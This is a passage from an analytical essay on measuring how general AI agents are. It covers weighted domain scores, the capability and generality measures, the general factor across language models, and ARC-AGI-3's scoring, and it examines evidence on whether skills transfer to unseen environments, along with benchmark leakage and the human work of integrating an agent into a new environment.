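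The arithmetic mean also becomes stricter near the top of the scale. It hides a zero in one domain at 57% and can still hide one at 90%, but with ten equal domains, a system can't exceed 95% unless it scores more than 50% in every one of them. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) call a system "arguably only as strong as its weakest link", yet they use the ordinary total for their forecast. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

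The disagreement is about how well one ability can substitute for another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers make up for a model's lack of long-term storage by using its large working memory, feeding the relevant documents back in each time. They regard this as an inefficient workaround that fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Buying a kettle takes five minutes, so the workaround is good enough for that, but it might fail badly for an agent that has to run a warehouse for a year. No value of $p$ can be right for both jobs. Testers who score whole environments instead of faculties don't have to choose a value of $p$, because an agent whose poor memory matters in the warehouse will fail there.

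### Capability and generality

Two agents can also have the same average because one handles all the easy tasks and the other handles a scattering of easy and hard ones. In 2021 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to tell them apart, which Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, have since taken up for language models. It starts with a graph of an agent's success rate $\psi(h)$ at each level of difficulty $h$. Capability is the area under this curve,

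$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

and generality depends on how the area is arranged. An agent is perfectly general if it succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and fails at everything beyond it, so that the curve looks like a single step down. The departure from that ideal is the spread,

$$S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2}$$

and generality is $1/S$.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many puzzles at every level. Agent A solves every puzzle up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Agent B solves half the puzzles at every level, perhaps because it can solve puzzles made of words but not pictures. Both average 50% and have a capability of 5. For A, the integral in the spread formula is 12.5, so $S=\sqrt{25-25}=0$ and its generality is infinite. For B, the integral is 25, so $S=\sqrt{50-25}=5$ and its generality is 0.2.

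This difference matters to anyone who wants to use the agents. If A solves a puzzle of difficulty 4, it will solve every easier one, whereas B may solve a hard puzzle and still fail the easiest. Their averages also happen to be equal only because of the mix of difficulties in the test. If 80% of the puzzles had been below difficulty 5, A would have scored 80% and B still 50%.

Generality in this sense differs from breadth, because breadth at a demanding level also requires high capability. An agent that solves every puzzle up to difficulty 1 and nothing else is perfectly general but almost useless.

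The weakness of this measure is that someone has to choose the difficulty scale. If we measure difficulty in hours of human work, success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as difficulty rises, so the agents' curve is flat like B's and they aren't very general. But hours may be a poor measure of what is difficult for an AI, and on a different scale the same results might form a curve closer to a step.

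Dhar and colleagues adopt the idea but change the formula. They measure spread as the dispersion of successes around their average difficulty,

$$S^2=\int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

where $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the agent solves. This still ranks A above B, with generalities of 0.31 and 0.15. However, an agent that solves every puzzle from 0 to 10 gets only 0.11, which makes it less general than B, an agent that fails half of them. Successes spread over a wider range of difficulty whenever an agent improves, so this formula counts improvement as specialisation. The 2021 version doesn't have this fault, and testers should use that one.

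### The general factor across models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying quantity, now called *g* or the general factor, explains this pattern. Researchers have looked for something similar in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

The usual methods are factor analysis and principal component analysis. Both compute a single weighted sum of the test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models. If that sum accounts for nearly all of the differences, a model's results on a few tests are enough to predict its results on the rest. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that, for people, such a sum typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences.

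The first such study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors rather than one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews that study and two from 2024, one by Ilić and Gignac and the other by Ruan and colleagues, then adds a new analysis.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of largest factor |
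|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 34 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% of variance |
| Kearns | large leaderboard sample | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of variance |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, since "shared variance" excludes variance specific to a single test. They also depend on which models and tests a researcher includes. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, two kinds of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and the 19 models range from Llama 2 to OpenAI's o1-preview. A large first factor is unsurprising with so few tests and such a wide gap between the oldest and newest models.

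Larger language models do better at almost everything, which would make all the scores rise together even if the skills had nothing else in common. The correlation between scores is therefore not enough to show that language models have general intelligence, or more of it than people do. Kearns tested the effect of size with 19 sets of reasoning problems and found an average correlation between them of 0.64. After removing the part of each score that a model's size could predict, the average was 0.48, so size explains some of the pattern but much of it remains. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to the resources behind a model, though, and differences in training data or method could explain more of it.

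Krakauer ran a similar check for release date, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Removing the trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. When Kearns stretched the scores near 0% and 100%, the 72% factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size to the model barely changed these shares, to 41%, 36% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because of the change of scale, not the allowance for size, and the case for size rests on the correlations. The number of "intelligences" in a set of benchmarks can also depend on whether an improvement from 95% to 99% counts the same as one from 50% to 54%.

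Krakauer argues that the general factor is now breaking up as companies build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The later group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Those four also differ less in overall strength, which shrinks correlations. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing sample, the share never fell below 90%.

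Krakauer also subtracts the general factor, finds that the remainders are mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, and interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Most of the negative correlation results from the subtraction itself. The five tests have almost equal weights in the factor, so each model's remainders add up to nearly zero, and positive remainders on some tests must be offset by negative ones on others. With five tests, this makes the average correlation about −0.25 whether or not any model specialises. The pairs of tests that stay positively correlated are more informative. These are competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

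Even if all these doubts were settled and one factor explained all the variation in scores, it wouldn't follow that any of the models was general. Suppose three models solve 30%, 60% and 90% of a set of programming problems, and 1%, 2% and 3% of a set of visual puzzles. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and the first factor accounts for 100% of the variance, but the best model fails 97% of the puzzles. These methods subtract each test's average before looking for factors, which discards the information that every model did badly on the puzzles.

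A test that every model fails completely has no variance, so it can't enter the analysis at all. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the domain that contributed most to the difference between the averages earlier in this section, so a study of those two models would have to drop it. A general factor shows that a model that is better than others at one thing is probably better at other things too. Testers can use it to predict a missing benchmark score, but not to measure how many things the model can do.

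Even for comparing models, a single factor leaves out a lot. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, found that models with similar overall scores have visibly different profiles across its seven categories. On *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were among the leaders overall, but no model led in every domain.

### Generality as a multitask learning problem

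Dhar and colleagues think evaluators should stop treating scores as evidence of an underlying intelligence. They argue that people who use tests of intelligence to judge AI make three assumptions: that a good system should handle many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks can represent all the others (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that causes success (realism). They think only generality is necessary.

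They illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first tries to do well across all three sports. The second assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third tries to build in "athletic intelligence", but no single quantity meets the conflicting demands of the three games. The story clarifies the position but doesn't prove much, because the results are invented.

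The more serious argument is that scores on different tests may correlate because tasks overlap in what they require, and a system that learns many tasks at once can reuse what they have in common. This could produce a general factor without any single faculty behind it, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916. Dhar and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that if the overlap explains the correlations, there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. That seems right for measurement, since a tester can count the environments an agent handles without knowing why it succeeds. The cause matters more for predicting how the agent will do in a very different environment.

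In place of intelligence they propose the framework of multitask learning, the branch of machine learning in which one system learns many tasks together. Tasks come at random from some larger collection $Q$, and the evaluator wants to know how well the system would do on average over all of $Q$, including tasks that it has never attempted:

$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right]$$

where $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s performance on task $t$. This is just an average, and later in the paper they argue that an average can't tell apart agents like A and B, which is why they bring in the difficulty curve. The two definitions of generality sit awkwardly together. It is best to treat them as answers to separate questions, one about how much an agent can do and the other about how predictably.

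The framework's practical benefit is showing how uncertainty shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Dhar and colleagues claim that testing on $n$ tasks, with $m$ questions each, reduces the error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nm}$. By that formula, a tester could make up for having few tasks by asking more questions about each. Their proof doesn't support the formula. In it, they correctly identify one error from asking only some of the possible questions within each task, which shrinks with $\sqrt{m}$, and another from sampling only some of the possible tasks, which shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$, but they leave the second out of the final formula.

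Suppose an agent's true success rate varies across environments with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If a tester samples nine environments, her estimate of the overall average has a standard error of 10 points, even if she asks a million questions in each. She needs 36 environments to halve that error. A benchmark with 10,000 questions from four websites may therefore measure performance on those four very precisely but be a poor guide to performance on a fifth.

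Dhar and colleagues also answer two practical objections. The first is that the field already uses multitask learning. They reply that developers train models on many tasks but often judge them by a few famous tests. The second is that a specialised system is good enough if it works. They reply that narrow systems tend to be brittle and hard to maintain as needs change. This warning is fair, but it applies mainly to companies whose work changes often.

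The guarantee covers only new tasks from the collection that the tester sampled. If the sample came from office software, the tester can use the theory to estimate performance on another office program but not on an unfamiliar game. A high average is also not evidence of transfer between environments.

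## Testing whether skills transfer to unseen environments

An agent can handle many environments without transferring skills between them, like the system of three specialist programs described earlier. Testing it in a new environment can reveal this, but the tester also needs some idea of how much the agent already knew.

### Chollet's theory of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a high score on a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. DQN's 38 days of play per Atari game were skill bought with practice. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For a single task, the core of his formula is

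$$\theta\cdot\frac{GD}{P+E}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of skill the system reaches, $P$ is the relevant knowledge it had at the start, and $E$ is the relevant information it gains from experience. $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, is how much of the solution the training material leaves for the system to work out. Chollet expresses $GD$, $P$ and $E$ as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. The full formula then averages over training histories and over a chosen range of tasks.

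Suppose two agents become equally good at a warehouse program, so they would tie on a leaderboard. After training, each still had to work out half the solution, so $GD=0.5$. The first agent had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.1, so its skill counts for $0.5/0.2=2.5$ times $\theta$. The second had 0.3 of each, so its skill counts for only $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$ times $\theta$.

These program lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, so Chollet's score, like Legg and Hutter's, can't be computed. With language models, outsiders also rarely know what was in the training data, so they can't estimate $P$ even roughly. Chollet's practical answer was to build tests that need only "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as the fact that objects persist and move as wholes. A system therefore gains little from knowing more.

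*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The doubt seems reasonable, since an experienced surgeon who has become slow to learn new techniques is still intelligent. But it matters less here, because a company that wants to connect an agent to unfamiliar software needs to know how quickly the agent will learn it, whether or not that ability is called intelligence.

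Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A noughts-and-crosses program that looks up every possible position doesn't generalise at all. A spam filter generalises locally, to new examples of a familiar kind. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the designers didn't foresee, as when a household robot makes coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. Extreme generalisation extends to new kinds of task that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and people are his only clear example.

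At any of these degrees, a situation can be new to the system but familiar to its developers. Chollet uses the term developer-aware generalisation for coping with situations that neither has met. A held-out environment has to be new to the people who wrote the harness as well as to the model.

### Two measures of transfer

The simplest practical measure is the ratio of an agent's performance in unseen environments to its performance in those it trained on. An agent that completes 80% of orders in the shops it trained on and 60% in new shops has a ratio of 0.75.

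That looks like good transfer, but the agent might have completed 60% of orders in the new shops before any training. It is safer to compare gains. If $S$ and $H$ are the scores in seen and held-out environments, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after training, then

$$R=\frac{H_1-H_0}{S_1-S_0}$$

If the untrained agent had scored 30% in the familiar shops and 60% in the new ones, $R$ would be zero, because training would have added 50 points in the familiar shops and none in the new ones.

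The other measure is the saving in interactions. Let $N_0$ be the number of actions, attempts or requests for help that a fresh copy of the agent needs in a new environment, and $N_1$ the number that an experienced copy needs. The saving is

$$S_{\text{saved}}=1-\frac{N_1}{N_0}$$

If the fresh copy takes 200 actions to learn a program and the experienced copy takes 140, experience has saved 30% of the actions. A negative saving means that experience slowed learning. This measure can show progress even when both copies eventually succeed every time. But a failure has to count as at least as many actions as the slowest success, or an agent could lower its count by giving up early.

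The "fresh" copy of a large language model normally keeps everything the model learned before release and lacks only the experience under study, because retraining the model from scratch for each test is impractical. The saving therefore measures how much that experience helped, but not how much the original training contributed.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's theory led to the ARC tests, the third of which puts agents in unfamiliar games. This test has 135 games, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Of these, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private and used for competitions. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics.

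Each game displays a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though not every game allows all of these. The prompt says only that this is a game and that the goal is to win. The agent must find out what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to achieve it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and nothing moves while the agent thinks. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries.

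The ARC Prize Foundation set the human standard by paying members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, while the Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. No player saw the same game twice. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

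The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency or RHAE, compares the agent's number of actions with a person's. For one level, it is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a_l$ is the agent's number of actions and $h_l$ is the human baseline, the median among first-time players who completed the level. With an even number of players, the slower of the middle two sets the baseline. If it is 20 actions, an agent that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. An agent that takes 16 would score 156% without the cap, and gets 115%. Official tests stop an agent after five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for finishing a level is 4%.

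The cap is easy to get wrong. It rose from 1.0 to 1.15 on 14 April, and the baseline changed from the second-best player to the median, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The paper's printed formula squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow a score of 132% on a level, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. The ARC Prize Foundation's official rules also gave 1.15 as of early November 2026.

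Later levels count for more. Real games have at least six levels, but take one with five, each with a baseline of 20. An agent finishes the first four in 20, 16, 25 and 40 actions and fails the fifth, so its level scores are 100%, 115%, 64%, 25% and 0%. Weighting them by level number gives

$$\frac{1(1.00)+2(1.15)+3(0.64)+4(0.25)+5(0)}{15}=41\%$$

It couldn't have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, however quickly it had played, because a second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average of the game scores.

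In *momom2's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user momom2 calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the metric to produce it. The objection is partly right, because the human 100% doesn't describe an average person. In the Foundation's figures for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and people who fail a level don't count towards its baseline, so first-time players as a group would score below 100%. momom2 also correctly complains that the score doesn't show superhuman play, because an agent that needs half as many actions as the median player on every level gets the same 100% as one that matches the median. But momom2 goes too far in calling the metric almost binary, since an agent that takes 25% more actions than the baseline still gets 64%.

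The AI score in this comparison is also out of date. The best model scored 0.5% at launch in March 2026, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher.

RHAE counts moves in the game but not reasoning steps, internal tool calls, time or money, so an agent can think for an hour before each move without lowering its score. It also doesn't account for what the system learned beforehand, which is the $P$ in Chollet's formula. The games involve no language, specialist knowledge or colleagues, and most people who finish one do so in less than ten minutes. Success is therefore limited evidence that a system could do a month's work in an accounting program.

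A good score in an unseen game does not necessarily show transfer either. Before the launch, the Foundation ran a 30-day contest in the summer of 2025 with three public games and three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% on the hidden games and completed 18 levels. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, so it made fewer moves that did nothing. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71% by building a map of the game states it had reached. The Foundation describes both as informed search that relied on chance to find a winning combination. A method like this can work in a new game without having learned anything from an old one. The organisers would have had to run each program with and without experience of the public games to find out whether that experience helped.

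### Training in one environment and testing in others

In March 2026, Xi, Guo and colleagues made that comparison in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They trained two small language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Each training run used one of five text environments: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). They then tested every trained model in all five, with eight attempts per task.

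The table shows how many points the larger model gained or lost compared with its untrained version. The figures on the diagonal are for the environment it trained in.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
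| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments, so $R$ is about 0.08. For the smaller model, the average gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points, so $R$ is about 0.07. Across both models, scores rose in 28 of the 40 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment, so transfer was common, although the average gains were small.

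Transfer also depended heavily on the target environment. Every kind of training helped in BabyAI and TextCraft, which need little background knowledge. Performance in ALFWorld and SearchQA was much harder to improve by training in other environments. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict rules about valid actions and unhelpful feedback. For example, ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which gives a model new to the environment no clue about what to try next.

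The worst result was the 18-point fall in WebShop after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on the list and did poorly without it. This may partly explain the fall, but it can't fully explain it, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score by 13 points, from 15.3 to 28.4. The order of training had similarly large effects. Models trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA beat models trained in the reverse order by 15.6 points in TextCraft and 10 points in ALFWorld. Averaging eight attempts reduces the effect of chance in testing but not in training, so a tester should repeat the training runs before relying heavily on the result for any single pairing.

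Both models are small and several generations old, so the 0.08 figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for current systems. The study's design is still useful, and its results give a reason to be cautious about tests in a single environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Researchers who tested only in WebShop would therefore have reported excellent generalisation.

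### More attempts, more tasks or more environments

The gap between those 60 points and the average of 3.4 shows why it matters what the training varied. The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) separates three practices that researchers often call "environment scaling".

Trajectory scaling collects more or better records of an agent doing the same tasks, such as a thousand more attempts to buy a kettle. Task scaling adds new goals under the same rules, such as returning an order or finding the cheapest toaster in the same shop. Environment scaling, in the stricter sense, changes the rules, meaning the available actions, their effects, what the agent can observe or what feedback it gets. A shop that takes typed commands and sells through auctions would be a new environment.

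Zhang and colleagues count work as more than task scaling only if it produces a reusable environment with changed rules. Checking that a website works for particular tasks isn't enough, so they classify one generator of artificial websites as task scaling. A developer could build a thousand shop websites and still not meet their criterion.

They also offer a mathematical test of whether two environments really differ. The test compares the observations and feedback that each strategy in some set would produce in both environments. The distance between the environments is the largest difference any of these strategies would show. If it is zero, the agent can't tell the environments apart, however different their code. The test therefore identifies environments that differ only in their code, but it also counts trivial changes as differences. Painting the shop's buttons green changes what the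 agent observes, so the distance is no longer zero, although there is almost nothing new to learn.

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents won't learn to cope with new rules unless training keeps changing the rules. Xi and colleagues' results only partly support this. Training in WebShop alone raised the larger model's TextCraft score by 7.1 points, and adding a second training environment increased the gain to between 10.1 and 15.6 points, depending on the environment. But all three models trained first in TextCraft and then in a second environment did worse in ALFWorld than the untrained model. Two environments are too small a sample of possible rules to refute the argument, but the experiment does show that adding environments can hurt performance.

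### Learning from a stream of tasks

Agents can also learn while they work, either by keeping notes in the harness or by updating the model's weights. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared the two methods in November using ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver uses examples to work out a hidden rule that turns an input grid into an output grid.

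The agent attempts 200 puzzles in a row, based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times with a new input, often after a long gap. For each puzzle, the agent can ask for up to eight worked examples and submit up to eight wrong answers, losing one point for each. If it fails the puzzle, it loses the full 16 points. After the 200 puzzles, the experimenters freeze the agent and give it two tests of 100 puzzles. The seen test uses the same 25 rules with new inputs, and the held-out test uses 100 rules the agent hasn't seen. The score is how many fewer points the agent loses than an identical agent whose memory the experimenters wipe before every puzzle.

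| What the agent keeps | Model | Saving on seen rules | Saving on held-out rules |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Worked examples it has paid for | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| One tested program per rule | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Its own notes, in a standard harness | Qwen3.5-9B | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Notes and programs, with expert guidance | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Updated weights | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.57 | 0.29 |

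The second row shows how easily memory can be mistaken for general skill. An agent with a program for each rule saves 65% of the cost on old rules and almost nothing on new ones. Anyone who tested only with new inputs to old rules would conclude that the agent had become much better at puzzles.

None of the harness methods produced a measurable saving on held-out rules, even with a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, in three harnesses. A modest benefit is still possible, since the 95% interval for GLM's saving of 0.07 runs from −0.02 to 0.16. Some of the failures also had mundane causes. One harness showed the model only six of its stored notes, chosen before the puzzle was known, and GLM received the right note on just 40 of 154 occasions. But problems with storing and retrieving notes can't explain the whole result, because with expert guidance GLM did store and reuse its programs, and they still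 didn't help with new rules.

Only weight training clearly transferred to held-out rules. The saving there was 0.29 (interval 0.23 to 0.35), about half the saving on rules seen in training. The method, DAgger, had Qwen play and trained it to imitate what GLM would have done in the same positions. GLM could read expert guidance that Qwen never saw.

The 0.29 is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, Qwen partly learned how to operate the harness. Before training, it solved only 18 of the 100 held-out puzzles inside the harness, compared with 31 in a simple loop without tools. After training, it solved between 47 and 52. So about 13 of the roughly 30 extra puzzles only made up for the unfamiliar harness, though the rest suggest that Qwen also got better at the puzzles themselves. Second, Qwen had a stronger teacher, GLM, so some of the improvement may be GLM's existing puzzle-solving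 skill passed on, rather than anything Qwen could have learned from 25 rules by itself. Lenton and colleagues' attempts to train Qwen without a teacher failed.

More variety helped at first, but the gain then levelled off. The held-out saving rose to 0.40 when the system learned from two users at once, each with 25 rules of their own, and was 0.39 with four users and 100 rules. The number of puzzles grew with the number of rules, so the extra practice may explain some of the improvement.

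All of this is transfer between tasks under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, because the grids, actions and feedback stay the same. That probably helps explain why held-out gains were about half the seen gains here but less than a tenth in Xi and colleagues' experiment, where the rules of interaction changed too. The two experiments' scores and training methods also differ too much for an exact comparison.

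### False positives and how to check for them

Even a careful held-out test can suggest transfer that isn't there, for example if the test has leaked. In the extreme case, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human solutions. Leaks into a model's training data are harder to see. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC's colour code does. This is strong evidence that the training data included ARC material, but not that it included the private answers, and Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell how much the material had raised the score.

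One easy check is to swap the digits at random. The logic of the puzzle stays the same, so a model that understands it should do equally well, while one that relies on familiar patterns should do worse. A stronger check is to write new environments and have people try both the old and the new ones. Suppose people score 70% on the old set and 68% on the new one, while the model falls from 70% to 45%. The new set's slightly greater difficulty explains only about two of the model's 25 lost points. Without the human scores, a tester couldn't separate leakage from difficulty. For instance, the gap between ARC-AGI-3's public and private games is weak evidence of leakage, because the designers made the private games harder. Lenton and colleagues keep 50 private rules for checking other teams' results, but AI models wrote and calibrated them and no person has tried them, so there are no human scores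 to compare.

Keeping a benchmark's puzzles private doesn't make them unfamiliar to a model that has trained on close imitations. A company can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the benchmark's style, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC competition with 24%, relied heavily on artificial puzzles, which the contest allowed. Chollet and colleagues believe that commercial models have also become overfitted to the ARC format, whether accidentally or deliberately. The Foundation tries to limit this by reporting official scores only for general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for the games, but it can't inspect how a company trained its model.

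Testers can check whether skills transfer by running the same model on a second set of unfamiliar environments that its developers had no reason to target. If a new version rises from 20% to 70% on ARC-AGI-3 but stays at 30% on an unannounced collection of text puzzles, it has probably learned to play ARC-like games rather than how to learn new games. The second set is useful only while it remains obscure, so testers need to keep making new ones.

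Shared components are a subtler problem. The program that generates Continual-ARC's puzzles builds all 400 original training rules from one library of 160 simple functions. Lenton and colleagues accept that their seen and held-out rules share components, so an agent could do well on a "new" rule by recombining familiar ones. This is real and useful transfer, but it wouldn't help with a rule made of unfamiliar components. To measure how far transfer extends, a tester could hold out components instead of whole rules, for example by excluding every puzzle that involves reflection from training and then testing only on those puzzles.

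The Foundation considers two of its games too similar if one program can solve both while being at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If each game takes 400 lines to solve, the pair is too similar when a joint program needs 400 lines or fewer. Changing only the color of a game's buttons would therefore not make it count as a different game. The test is lenient, though, because a pair with a 450-line joint program would pass even though the two solutions share most of their code.

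Test environments that resemble the training environment can also inflate an average. The largest transfer in Xi and colleagues' table, 18.5 points, was from SearchQA to WebShop, which both depend on searching. The untrained model pasted the customer's whole request into the search box, whereas the model trained on SearchQA had learned to search for the key details. That skill helps with online shopping but not with kitchen tasks. Without the transfers between these two environments, the larger model's average held-out gain falls from 3.4 points to 2.7.

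A tester should sort environments into genres before seeing any results and hold out a whole genre at a time. She can also break a convention that players of the genre take for granted, for example by building a shop whose search box returns everything except what the customer typed. An agent that can learn new rules should notice after a few searches and adapt, while one that has only learned how shops usually work will keep repeating the same query. People will make mistakes too, so the tester should compare the number of searches the agent needs with the number that first-time human customers need.

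## Counting the human work each new environment requires

Before an agent can search an unfamiliar online shop, somebody has to connect it to the website and decide how to tell a correct order from a wrong one. Test scores don't include this work, so a tester who wants to know how general an agent is also needs a record of it, with an entry for each kind of work.

### What goes into the account book

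Eight items cover most of the work. The table illustrates them with an agent that has to start using a company's warehouse program.

| Item | Example | When people do the work | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and permissions | Creating an account and limiting what the agent can change | For each environment | The customer |
| Observations and actions | Turning stock screens into text, and the model's replies into clicks | For each environment, or once per shared interface | The agent's developer or the program's owner |
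| Written instructions | Explaining the firm's rules on returns | General prompt once, local rules for each environment | The developer and the customer |
| Tools | A function that looks up a parcel | Once for general tools, otherwise for each environment | The developer |
| Memory and control logic | Keeping notes between shifts, asking for approval before large orders | Once if general, otherwise for each environment | The developer |
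| Extra training | Collecting examples and adjusting the model's weights | Once for broad training, otherwise for each environment | The model company or the customer |
| Tests that judge success | Checking that the right parcel left the right shelf | For each environment | The customer, or a benchmark's designers |
| Upkeep | Repairing the connection after an update | For as long as anyone uses the agent | Whoever maintains the connection |

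The last column matters because work can shift from one party to another without shrinking. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) kept one agent unchanged across three benchmarks, but somebody had to supply each environment with a written description and with software that accepted the agent's actions and returned files. The agent's developer could truthfully report zero hours per environment, so a tester should count the hours spent on both the agent and the environment.

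Even benchmarks, which are designed for other people to use, take work to connect to an agent. ICLR Blogposts' *Ready For General Agents?* compares several. In Tau-Bench, a test of customer service, an agent sends messages to a customer or calls tools. In WebArena it clicks, scrolls and types in a browser, and in Terminal-Bench it enters commands. An agent built for one of them can't act in the others until somebody writes a translation. Teams may also have to write or edit the instructions. SWE-Bench gives the agent a software issue to solve but no standard explanation of how to submit the solution or how the benchmark will check it, so each team writes its own. Tau-Bench does supply instructions, but they mix the company's policy with rules for one kind of agent, such as replying in valid JSON (a structured text format). Anyone who brings a different kind of agent has to separate the two.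 A mistake in any of this work will look like a failure by the agent.

Tests are easy to forget, because a benchmark comes with them already written. A company that installs an agent in its own warehouse has no such tests, and without them it can run the agent but can't know whether the agent has reached the stated level. It can't rely on the vendor's tests either. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic that did far worse in hospitals than in Epic's internal validation. Once a test exists, the company can use it on every agent it tries. A tester comparing two agents in the same environment should therefore leave out the tests they share and count only the extra checking that one of them needs.

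An integration can need upkeep when the model changes, even if the environment stays the same. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found that harnesses, prompts and tests tend to fit one model's behavior. A newer, more capable model can break them, and one team they interviewed had to keep old models running beside the new ones. An upgrade that makes the model more general may add to the integration work for a while.

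### The cost of one more environment

The formula for $H(n)$ in the first section took the required level of performance as given. If $q$ is that level, such as completing 80% of tasks, the total cost for $n$ environments becomes

$$C(n,q)=F+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i(q)$$

where $F$ is again the shared work, and $c_i(q)$ is everything that environment $i$ adds to the account book, including upkeep over some stated period. The marginal cost is what one more environment adds:

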